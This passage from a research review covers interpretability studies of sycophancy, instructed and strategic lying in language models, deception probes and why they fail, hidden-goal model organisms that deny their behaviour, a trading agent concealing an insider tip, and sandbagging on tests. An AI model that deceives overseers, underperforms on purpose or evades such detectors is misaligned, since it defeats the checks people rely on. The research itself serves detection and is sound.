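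Pandey's main comparison uses two kinds of prompt. In one, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. (Pandey calls this second task "factual lying", although the model is only judging a statement.) Each comes in a version with a right answer and a version with a wrong one, and the two tasks use different facts. Every attention head then gets a score for each task:

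importance = length of (average output with a wrong answer − average output with a right answer)

An attention head scores high if its output changes a lot when the stated answer is wrong. A head's output is what it adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For a model with N heads, Pandey takes the top √N heads for each task, rounded up, and counts how many are on both lists. If the two rankings were unrelated, about one head would be on both.

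Across the twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top sycophancy heads were also top heads for judging statements, with a median of 67%. A similar comparison with instructed lying in seven models gave an overlap of 25% to 74%.

| Model | Top heads per task | Shared by sycophancy and judging statements | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
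| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

A control on Gemma-2-2B supports the idea that these heads respond to correctness. The overlap stayed at 13 of 15 when the true-or-false task was replaced with another that required judging correctness, and fell to 5 when that judgement was removed. But the score measures how much a head's output changes, not how much that change affects the model's output. When Pandey ranked heads by the effect of patching each one, 10 of the top 15 were shared in Gemma-2-2B and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

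Shared heads could still work differently in each task, so Pandey used path patching to compare the connections between them. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component. Path patching changes only what one later head, or the final output, receives from that head, so it measures each connection's effect separately. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects in the sycophancy task correlated at 0.993 with those in the true-or-false task. Correlations involving instructed lying were at least 0.973, and Phi-4, a model from a different developer, gave similar results. In Llama-3.3-70B, tracing connections between heads would have taken too much computing power, so Pandey tested only each head's direct effect on the output.

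The name "sycophancy heads" is somewhat misleading, because Pandey found them by comparing cases where the user was wrong with cases where the user was right, not replies that agree with replies that object. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) conclude that these heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Part of the signal could also be preparation for a negative answer, since both tasks require a verdict. In Gemma, one end of the shared direction promotes words such as "neither" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yup" and "agreed".

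### What happens when the heads are silenced

Setting the shared heads' outputs to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, so in this model the heads normally help it to disagree. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. This is odd, because Pandey chose these heads partly for their response to isolated false statements. The model can evidently judge such statements without them, so they can't be the only place where it represents falsity.

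In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads instead lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. The model had agreed with every wrong user in the test set before the heads were zeroed, so the rate could only fall. Its accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing if half the statements are true, so it gives little evidence of whether any knowledge survived.

The same model, Qwen3-8B, provides some of the better evidence that a network can detect a user's mistake and still agree. Pandey trained a probe on the model's activations to identify when a user was wrong, and it separated isolated true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.85. The activations therefore contained information about falsity even though the model always agreed.

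In models with 70 billion weights, ablation no longer shows that the heads are necessary. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. Pandey suggests that other components make up for the loss, a common problem in large models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the rise was 3 points. The model's low initial sycophancy rate of 3.5%, the explanation offered, doesn't account for this small rise, because a low rate leaves plenty of room for an increase. Removing the sycophancy direction from the same model's whole residual stream raised the rate by 27 points. Patching the shared heads had an effect in both 70B models, but it restored only about 13% of the difference between runs with a right answer and runs with a wrong one.

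Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and explicitly makes no claim about intent. An attention head's response to the false statement "The capital is Sydney" in a quiz question is not evidence that the model intends to deceive anyone.

The results also don't fully extend to opinions, which can't be factually wrong. On claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", many of the same heads rank highly, but they write in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. Silencing these heads had small effects that differed in sign between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared replies that gave in to a user with replies that held firm. The directions for giving in on facts and on opinions were closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (a cosine similarity of 0.84)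 but not in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). The separation between the two kinds of agreement therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on whether researchers look for a false claim or for a reply that gives in.

### Training can change the behaviour and leave the heads

Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights and differ only in post-training, so they show what newer post-training changed.

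| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with wrong users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Top heads shared with judging statements | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Rise in agreement when the sycophancy direction is removed | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Sycophancy fell roughly tenfold, but most of the shared heads remained. Pandey found something similar after using preference training to discourage sycophancy in two smaller models. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but probes trained on sycophancy still worked about as well on false statements as they had before the preference training.

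Pandey interprets this to mean that the training masked the circuit without removing it, so sycophancy might return under the right prompt. But a model needs a falsity signal to contradict a mistaken user, so a good correction would probably keep it. The survival of the heads therefore does not show that the tendency to agree has survived. The larger effect of removing the direction fits this reading, because removal should affect a model more if it relies more on the signal to disagree.

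Ying and colleagues found that post-training does change how some of this information is arranged. Probes trained on factual truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. Pandey attributes such poor transfer to probes that pick up features specific to one task, and reports that a probe trained on sycophancy detected false statements in Gemma-2-2B with an AUROC of 0.83. The two studies also use different labels, which seems at least as important. Pandey's probe is trained to detect, before the model replies, whether the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues test whether the model has abandoned its own earlier answer. A user's error can be easy to detect even if the model's change of answer is not.

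### How an opinion changes the answer

Knowing that a model registers a user's mistake doesn't explain why the model agrees with it. Chen and colleagues traced part of how this agreement arises in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice science questions that each model answered correctly until a user suggested a wrong option.

The researchers ran each question in three versions: a plain one, one that added the user's wrong opinion, and one with no opinion but with two of the option letters swapped, so that the correct letter changed. The last version shows which components select an answer in general. They then copied the vector at the final token from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this had almost no effect on the letter-swapped version before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. In the version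 with the wrong opinion, copying the vector started to restore the original answer at about layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the final position several layers before the model selected an answer.

A few early "opinion heads" pass along the user's opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of these heads with their outputs from a run without the user's opinion cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the test used only questions on which the model had given in to the user. The heads seem to write a pointer to the user's preferred option rather than the option's content. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the output of a later head that retrieves the answer.

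Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, or stated the opinion only after the model had answered. When the user asked "Are you sure?", only 4 of the top 10 heads were the same, and several others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. So even sycophancy has more than one mechanism.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the later steps in a related setting, where a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. It identifies "decision heads" in the middle layers that copy whichever option they attend to. Earlier heads read keywords in the passage and change a one-dimensional feature on the option tokens, which redirects the decision heads' attention. For the main decision head in a Llama 3 model, restoring only its original attention pattern raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage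 points, while restoring its whole output raised it by 47. These findings held in four model families.

These accounts don't fit easily with the idea that the model first reaches the right answer and then overrides it. When Chen and colleagues converted each layer's activations into answer probabilities, the user's wrong answer rose from near chance, and the right answer did not lead at any earlier layer. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports similar evidence from tests of pressure from other models' wrong answers. Restoring the 100 features that pressure changed most lowered the probability of the suggested wrong answer by 21.9 points, but the correct answer gained only 3.5, and the rest went to other wrong answers. In multiple-choice tasks, an opinion may change how the model looks for an answer before it has reached one that it could override. Pandey's prompts directly ask the model to judge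 the user's claim, which may make it evaluate the claim in a way that these tasks do not.

The heads that carry an opinion come only partly from post-training. Seven of the ten strongest in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B were also among the ten strongest in its base model, but instruction tuning more than doubled their average effect. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. It is unknown why training strengthens one group and not the other, and *No Matter Who You Are* (October 2026) called the way post-training's internal changes produce sycophancy "insufficiently understood".

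### The true-false direction reverses across layers

The most recent evidence on instructed lying comes from *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which computed the truth direction separately for prompts that tell a model to be honest and prompts that tell it to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are nearly parallel once the model has separated true from false. From about layer 9, the lying direction rotates away from the honest one, passing through a right angle and ending almost opposite to it. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction and also appeared when the prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistake.

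Yang and colleagues found a different pattern for errors when they compared questions the model answered correctly in at least 8 of 10 attempts with questions it answered incorrectly in at least 8. For the questions it got wrong, true and false statements were harder to separate and didn't fall along a clear line in later layers, so there was no stable direction to turn. This is some evidence that a model starts from a representation of the truth when it lies, but not when it makes an error.

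The reversal is not specific to deception, however. It also occurred when a model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. A simple explanation would cover both tasks. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model did as instructed, so the answers always followed this pattern:

| Statement | Honest prompt | Lying prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
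| True | "True" | "False" |
| False | "False" | "True" |

If late layers mostly represent the word the model is about to output, subtracting the activations for false statements from those for true ones gives "True" minus "False" under the honest prompt and "False" minus "True" under the lying prompt. The two directions would then be opposite even if the model's representation of the fact had not changed. For this reason, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends separating the output symbol from the meaning of the answer. It also warns that a truth probe scoring below chance in deceptive contexts does not show that the truth was lost.

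Patching the average outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads from lying runs into honest runs shifted the model's answers towards the lie and also rotated the direction. Patching random heads had almost no effect on either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that the rotation causes the lie, and suggest that both have a common cause.

Following individual statements through the layers gives more information than the averages do. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on these paths to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. It was right 90% of the time, and 77% of the time on instructions with new wording, where guessing would give 33%. Failed and successful lies were similar along one direction, which seems to track the instruction, but differed along another, which tracks whether the model followed it.

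### From a falsity signal to a false answer

In several models with up to about 14 billion weights, researchers have identified some of the attention heads that carry the falsity signal and, in two models, the connections between them that matter. They do not know how the network works out that a claim is false. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to much the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, so Pandey infers that the vectors they read already contain the information. If so, the judgement must happen earlier in the network.

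The step from that signal to a false answer is less well understood. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can trace the influence of an opinion or a persuasive passage to the heads that select an option, and they have confirmed several of the links by intervention. But Chen and colleagues studied only factual questions with a single stated opinion, and it is unclear whether the same heads matter in an extended conversation. For instructed lying, researchers have found heads that shift the answer, but they can't yet explain in similar detail how the instruction reaches those heads and changes what they do. No one has shown how the opinion heads and the falsity heads interact, either. Both groups have been studied in Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could test this directly by silencing the opinion heads, first with the falsity heads intact and then with them disabled. If correct answers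 return only when the falsity heads are intact, the opinion normally overrides the signal. If they return in both cases, the opinion probably bypasses it.

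## Is there a known mechanism for deception that serves a goal?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced a mechanism for strategic deception from beginning to end, though researchers have found several possible parts of one, mostly in different models. Strategic deception takes more than lying on request, because the lie has to serve a goal. A model told to lie about Australia's capital needs little more than a representation of the correct answer and the instruction to lie in order to answer "Sydney".

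Consider a model that is selling a used car with a worn gearbox and tells the buyer that the car has no known faults. A full account of this as strategic deception would have four parts:

- Truth: a representation that the gearbox is worn, present while the model writes the opposite.
- The listener's belief: a representation of what the buyer knows, and of what the buyer will believe after reading the statement.
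- Advantage: a representation of what the model gains if the buyer believes it, such as a higher price.
- Selection: a step that makes the false statement more likely because of that advantage.

The word "because" makes the account testable. The lie should become less likely if the buyer already has a mechanic's report on the gearbox, or if honesty serves the goal better. Changing the corresponding representation inside the model should have the same effect. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the second part to psychology, where Wimmer and colleagues argued in 1983 that a deceiver has to treat the other person's false belief as a sub-goal.

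Plenty of misleading behaviour lacks some of these parts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably similar. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will conclude from it.

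### Four ways to mistake an output for a mechanism

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a machine whose output is determined by two coin tosses. The first determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the second determines whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says that it will trade and that it won't admit it. The second toss doesn't depend on the first or on what anyone believes, even though the combined output looks deceptive. Shkolnikov distinguishes four mistaken inferences that could lead a researcher to see deception in a case like this.

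| Name of the error | The mistaken inference |
| --- | --- |
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice, so it had made that choice at the time |
| Selection misattribution | The output is false, so the model gave the false answer the highest probability |
| Utility misattribution | The model favours the false answer, so it does so because misleading pays |
| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads because it pays, so the strategy or goal is its own |

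A guessing game illustrates deferred commitment. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over the ten options. For each model, the text was identical in every run up to that final question, so the activations were the same too. A model that answered 3 in one run and 7 in another therefore could not have been hiding a different number in each. The difference arose only when the model sampled its last answer.

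When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They can therefore keep track of a secret they can look up in the prompt, but this doesn't show that they could hold one in their activations alone. The game matters for deception research because other researchers had interpreted changing answers in a similar game as drift in the model's hidden belief. That drift almost disappeared when a choice was written into the prompt.

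Sampling also causes the second error. Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log and recorded the probability of each answer before sampling one. In most cases, the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. In the rest, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some that the model had rated less probable than the true answer. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the probabilities directly.

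### Does it matter what the listener knows?

Testing for the third error requires changing what the lie would achieve. Shkolnikov used a stock-trading scenario in which the model plays a trading system called Alpha. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger, and the log shows that it bought the shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether non-public information had reached it before the announcement. The measure compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

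preference for concealment = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha's report tells her. In the other, she has already seen the tip and knows that Alpha received it. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy hadn't seen the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. One would expect this difference if the models favoured concealment partly because it could mislead her.

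But the effect depends heavily on how Amy asks. The difference was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when admitting the tip meant answering "yes", and 8 and 1 when it meant answering "no". Some of the effect may also have a simpler explanation. The sentence about what Amy already knows contains the true answer to her question, that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public. Repeating that answer in the prompt could make the model more likely to give it, without any representation of Amy's beliefs. A prompt in which somebody other than Amy has seen the tip would help separate the two explanations. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the wording of Amy's belief was inconclusive.

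The experiments could not settle whether the payoff matters. Shkolnikov varied whether concealing the tip kept or forfeited the profits, but the models' answers to check questions did not reflect this difference reliably enough to test its effect. In an exploratory comparison, adding the sentence "Your objective is to maximise quarterly returns" raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment kept the profits and by 3 points when it forfeited them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. If the models were pursuing returns, the sentence should have lowered their preference for concealment when it forfeited the profits. The smaller increases in that condition could reflect some sensitivity to money, but the sentence may mostly have led the models to imitate a certain kind of trader.

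Giving Alpha a motive to hide the tip had much less effect than also telling it how, which raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov takes this as a reason not to credit models with inventing deceptive strategies, but accepts that training data could have supplied one. The result bears more on whose goal the deception serves than on whether a mechanism exists, since a model that lies effectively for a goal in its prompt would still need all four parts.

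### How a model keeps track of a false belief

Evidence about how models internally represent other people's beliefs comes mainly from stories that don't involve lying. In the standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model is asked where Sally will look. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues in 2024 trained linear probes on attention heads in two models with 7 billion weights each, and could read the character's belief separately from the actual state of the world.

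In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) patched every attention head in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time. They compared pairs of stories in which the character either saw the object move or missed it. To separate the belief from the answer, they had the belief go out of date in some pairs while the correct answer stayed the same, and changed only the answer in others.

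This revealed two largely separate groups of heads. Heads concentrated in layers 29 to 35 detect that the belief no longer matches the world, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieve the answer. When both the belief and the answer changed, the effect of patching each head was almost exactly the sum of its effects in the two simpler comparisons (correlation of 0.98). The first group seems to direct the second group's attention. When the researchers removed the false-belief signal just before the retrieval heads, those heads shifted most of their attention from the object's old location to its current one.

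The signal also applies to things other than beliefs. Nearly the same heads mattered when the story was about a photograph taken before the object moved. They also mattered for Python code in which a second variable holds either a copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, or the same list, which changes with it. A steering direction made from photograph prompts shifted the answer on the belief stories slightly more than one made from the belief stories themselves. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model uses a general detector for outdated representations, though it may have additional machinery for beliefs.

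A deceiver could use such a detector to notice that a buyer is unaware of a fault, but would also have to predict what the buyer will believe after hearing a particular sentence. The stories don't test this ability, and Sahin and colleagues did not examine whether the same heads affect what a model tells someone.

### The sentence at which deception becomes likely

The selection step is easier to study in models that write out their reasoning, because researchers can restart the reasoning at any sentence. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) does this in five environments. The models are never asked to deceive, but each environment rewards deception and has rules that determine mechanically whether it has occurred.

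| Environment | What counts as deceptive |
| --- | --- |
| Card game | Announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards played |
| Guiding someone through a maze, with pay per instruction | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest route |
| Investment advice on commission | Recommending the product that pays most commission and is worst for the client |
| Selling a used car | Hiding or playing down a known defect |
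| Negotiating a job offer | Claiming a better rival offer than the real one |

For a given piece of reasoning, Merrill and Srivastava keep the first *k* sentences, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in deception:

*p*(*k*) = deceptive continuations / 50

The study defines a commitment juncture as a sentence that raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 0.3. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 of 50 after it, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.7. To save computation, a search algorithm focuses on the stretch of reasoning where the share rises most. The study covers 100,000 pieces of reasoning by four models: GPT-OSS-20B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights.

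Junctures typically came somewhat after the midpoint of the reasoning. They appeared in 58% of deceptive cases in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 16% in GPT-OSS-20B and fewer than half in the other two models. Many deceptive cases therefore had no clear point of no return. In those cases, deception may have become likely gradually or been likely from the start.

Where there was a juncture, the text contained little useful information. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four environments and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.54, about chance, while those based on attention patterns reached 0.64 to 0.73. The most useful information was which parts of the text the model attended to and how that changed from one sentence to the next.

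The researchers then looked for attention heads that contribute to the deceptive sentence. At each point where a sentence had tipped the model towards deception, they paired that sentence with an honest alternative that could have followed the same reasoning. They replaced the outputs of selected heads during the deceptive sentence with their outputs during the honest one, and measured how much this lowered the deceptive sentence's probability. They chose the heads using only the card game, taking the smallest set that halved the probability. The set ranged from 8 heads (0.8% of the total) in R1-Distill Llama-8B to 128 (8.3%) in GPT-OSS-20B.

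In the four environments not used to choose these heads, patching them lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Patching the same number of random heads, including sets matched by layer, usually lowered it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Outputs copied from unrelated deceptive sentences also had less effect than those from the honest alternative, so disruption alone can't explain the result. In GPT-OSS-20B, though, adding an averaged deceptive direction to the same heads lowered the probability by 51%, so a wider range of interventions suppresses the sentence in this model.

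An honest alternative differs from the deceptive sentence in wording as well as in honesty, so patching heads that carry information about the wording would also make the original sentence less likely. Patching in a differently worded lie from the same point would show how much of the effect depends on honesty. The steering test comes closer to measuring behaviour. Adding an honest direction to the selected heads for 50 tokens reduced the rate of deception in the 7-billion-weight model from 63.0% to 51.9%, starting from ten points in each environment where deception was likely. The model could still turn to deception after the steering stopped, so longer steering might reduce deception further.

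Even if these heads promote deception, the study doesn't establish that they do so because deception serves the model's goal. In the maze, a model that misjudges the route counts as deceptive, a problem that Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge. The incentives also stay fixed within each environment. Researchers could give the used-car buyer a list of the defects, so that lying would gain nothing, and check whether these heads stop promoting it.

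### Instructed and spontaneous deception overlap

Instructed lying is much easier to produce than spontaneous deception, so it would help if the two worked the same way. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt described a scenario, stated a relevant fact and included a question about it. Some instructed the model to deceive or to be honest, while others only gave it a reason to deceive.

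In layer 35, the average-difference directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore share some, but far from all, of their representation.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with an AUROC of 0.999, while the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. When probes had to identify the type of deception, those trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it has to learn something more general. A probe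 trained on instructed examples can also rely on the effects of the instruction, which are absent in spontaneous deception.

Steering showed the opposite pattern for fabrication. A judge model gave the answers to the spontaneous prompts an average fabrication score of 6 out of 100. Adding the instructed direction raised this to 85, and adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, yet at that point a probe could barely tell whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously (AUROC 0.60). Here too, the directions that steer a model can differ from those active without intervention. All these results come from one model and scenarios written by another, so the size of the overlap may not generalise.

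### Why deception probes transfer unevenly

In the best-known attempt to detect strategic deception from activations, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) showed Llama-3.3-70B the same factual statements after instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they then tested such probes on a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed on safety tests. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

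Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a probe of this kind on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984 in a game where the model has to convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on questions about known facts where the model is under pressure to lie. On those questions, the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones.

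In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

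Researchers trained 2,000 probes to find out which training choices matter most. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that such probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. If so, there seem to be several kinds of intent. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets, against 0.689 for the probe trained with the original instructions. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset, such as one for concealment or one for lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. This last figure is an upper limit because they chose each probe after seeing its score. In a fairer test, on synthetic examples of known types, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases.

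Probes may also miss lies that a model learned in training, because the model may not represent them as false. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms, each with a hidden behaviour that it describes in its private reasoning but denies when asked. Detectors that rely on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original models to lie. On the model organisms, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance.

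More varied training data seems to help probes a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 160,000 transcripts of 28 kinds and tested them on seven model organisms from the earlier study and one of their own. For five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. But it worked about as well to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the strongest type of probe.

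Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly aim to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Their model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of the same denials to free users, so detection depends heavily on context. The goal is in the model's weights in both cases, but perhaps only the persona that serves business customers represents having it.

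### Deception features in the Secret Agenda game

Researchers often have another model label the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" are active when a model lies. The model played a hidden-role game as the secret leader of one team, and the other players asked which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

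In a Gemma model, most of the features whose labels mentioned deception stayed inactive during these lies, and the only one that activated reliably concerned secrecy. Turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the method can work for topics.

Each model played only 2 to 30 times, too few for useful error bars, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The "at least once" criterion is also easy to meet in a game whose rules reward lying. Smith and colleagues question whether a model playing such a character intends to deceive anyone, since it may treat the scene as fiction. Models often find such scenarios implausible, and recognising that a situation is staged can change their behaviour, as the blackmail test showed.

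The labelled features may have failed for a reason unrelated to the number of trials. A feature that responds to texts about deception, such as a novel about a traitor, wouldn't necessarily be active when a model writes "I am a Snail" while secretly leading the Slugs. The result is therefore evidence against relying on automatic labels, but not against the existence of a feature for deceiving. However, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unlabelled features, taken together, separated answers that made an insider trade from refusals. The most informative ones concerned trading and market regulation, so they may reflect the answers' topic rather than deception.

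### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also mislead its testers by doing worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, without stating a falsehood about itself. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) had four models with 20 to 70 billion weights answer the same questions both honestly and while deliberately underperforming. They mapped which attention heads' activity varied together and grouped the heads accordingly. When the models underperformed, connections within the groups became sparser in every model, with all four grouping methods. Rewording the honest prompt changed the connections less than underperforming did.

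Disabling the heads that lost the most connections restored more of the missing performance than disabling random heads did, and barely affected honest answers, so these heads help to produce the underperformance. The map shows which heads vary together but doesn't show what any of them computes. A prompt or special training made the models underperform, and an instruction to answer wrongly could produce the same pattern even if the models had no representation of a tester or of something to gain.

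Other evidence suggests that underperformance is hard to detect with general tools. In the comparison by Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging and the best specialised probe scored 0.657. Of the model organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the one that underperforms in mathematics was the hardest to detect, with a score of 0.63. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. This suggests that the model doesn't represent its denials as false unless the context contains evidence of its behaviour.

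### Which of the four parts have been found

| Part | Furthest result | Models | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | Localised: attention heads that carry a signal that a claim is false, shared by sycophancy and instructed lying | Several open models with up to about 14 billion weights | How the model works out that the claim is false |
| The listener's belief | Localised: heads that register an out-of-date belief | Qwen2.5-14B, with partial support from Gemma-2-27B | Any link to choosing what to tell the listener |
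| Advantage | Nothing located | None | Reliable evidence that the payoff affects the choice |
| Selection because of the advantage | Heads that make a deceptive sentence more likely | Four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights | Evidence that they respond to the advantage |

The missing representation of advantage is the most serious gap, because without it the heads in the last row could belong to a habit, an error or a role rather than to deception that serves a goal. Researchers also cannot assume that the other parts fit together, since they come from different models and tasks. Smith and colleagues add that there may be no shared mechanism, because behaviour that people describe in terms of beliefs and intentions need not have a common cause inside the network.

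## How does a model plan ahead before it writes?

Deceiving someone for a purpose requires planning, because the model has to choose its words for a later effect. Researchers have mostly studied planning in simpler settings, such as verse. A language model writes one token at a time, so it could produce a rhyming line by improvising and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also choose the last word first and write towards it. Both methods may produce the same line, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell which one it used.

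### A definition that can be tested

According to Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model plans for a word if it represents the word in advance and this representation has two effects:

- Forward planning: it causes the model to produce the word, later than the very next token.
- Backward planning: it causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for the word.

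Being able to read a future word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model planned it. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of the coming tokens, but counting doesn't require a plan. Showing that the representation of a future word later causes the model to write it (forward planning) is not enough either, because the representation may not affect the words in between. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", deleting a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" might stop the model from writing "Austin", but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

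Choosing between "a" and "an" is one of the simplest tasks that can require planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate other features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had gotten right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases it had gotten wrong. Neither change had much effect with nouns that take "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

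The intermediate step matters, because the accountant features promoted "an" much less when the researchers held all other features fixed, leaving only the direct effect that comes from similarity between the two directions. Hanna and Ameisen also think it unlikely that storing "an accountant" as a single phrase fully explains the result, because they found similar features when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" according to the result of a subtraction. The ability grows with model size. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

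### The carrot and the rabbit

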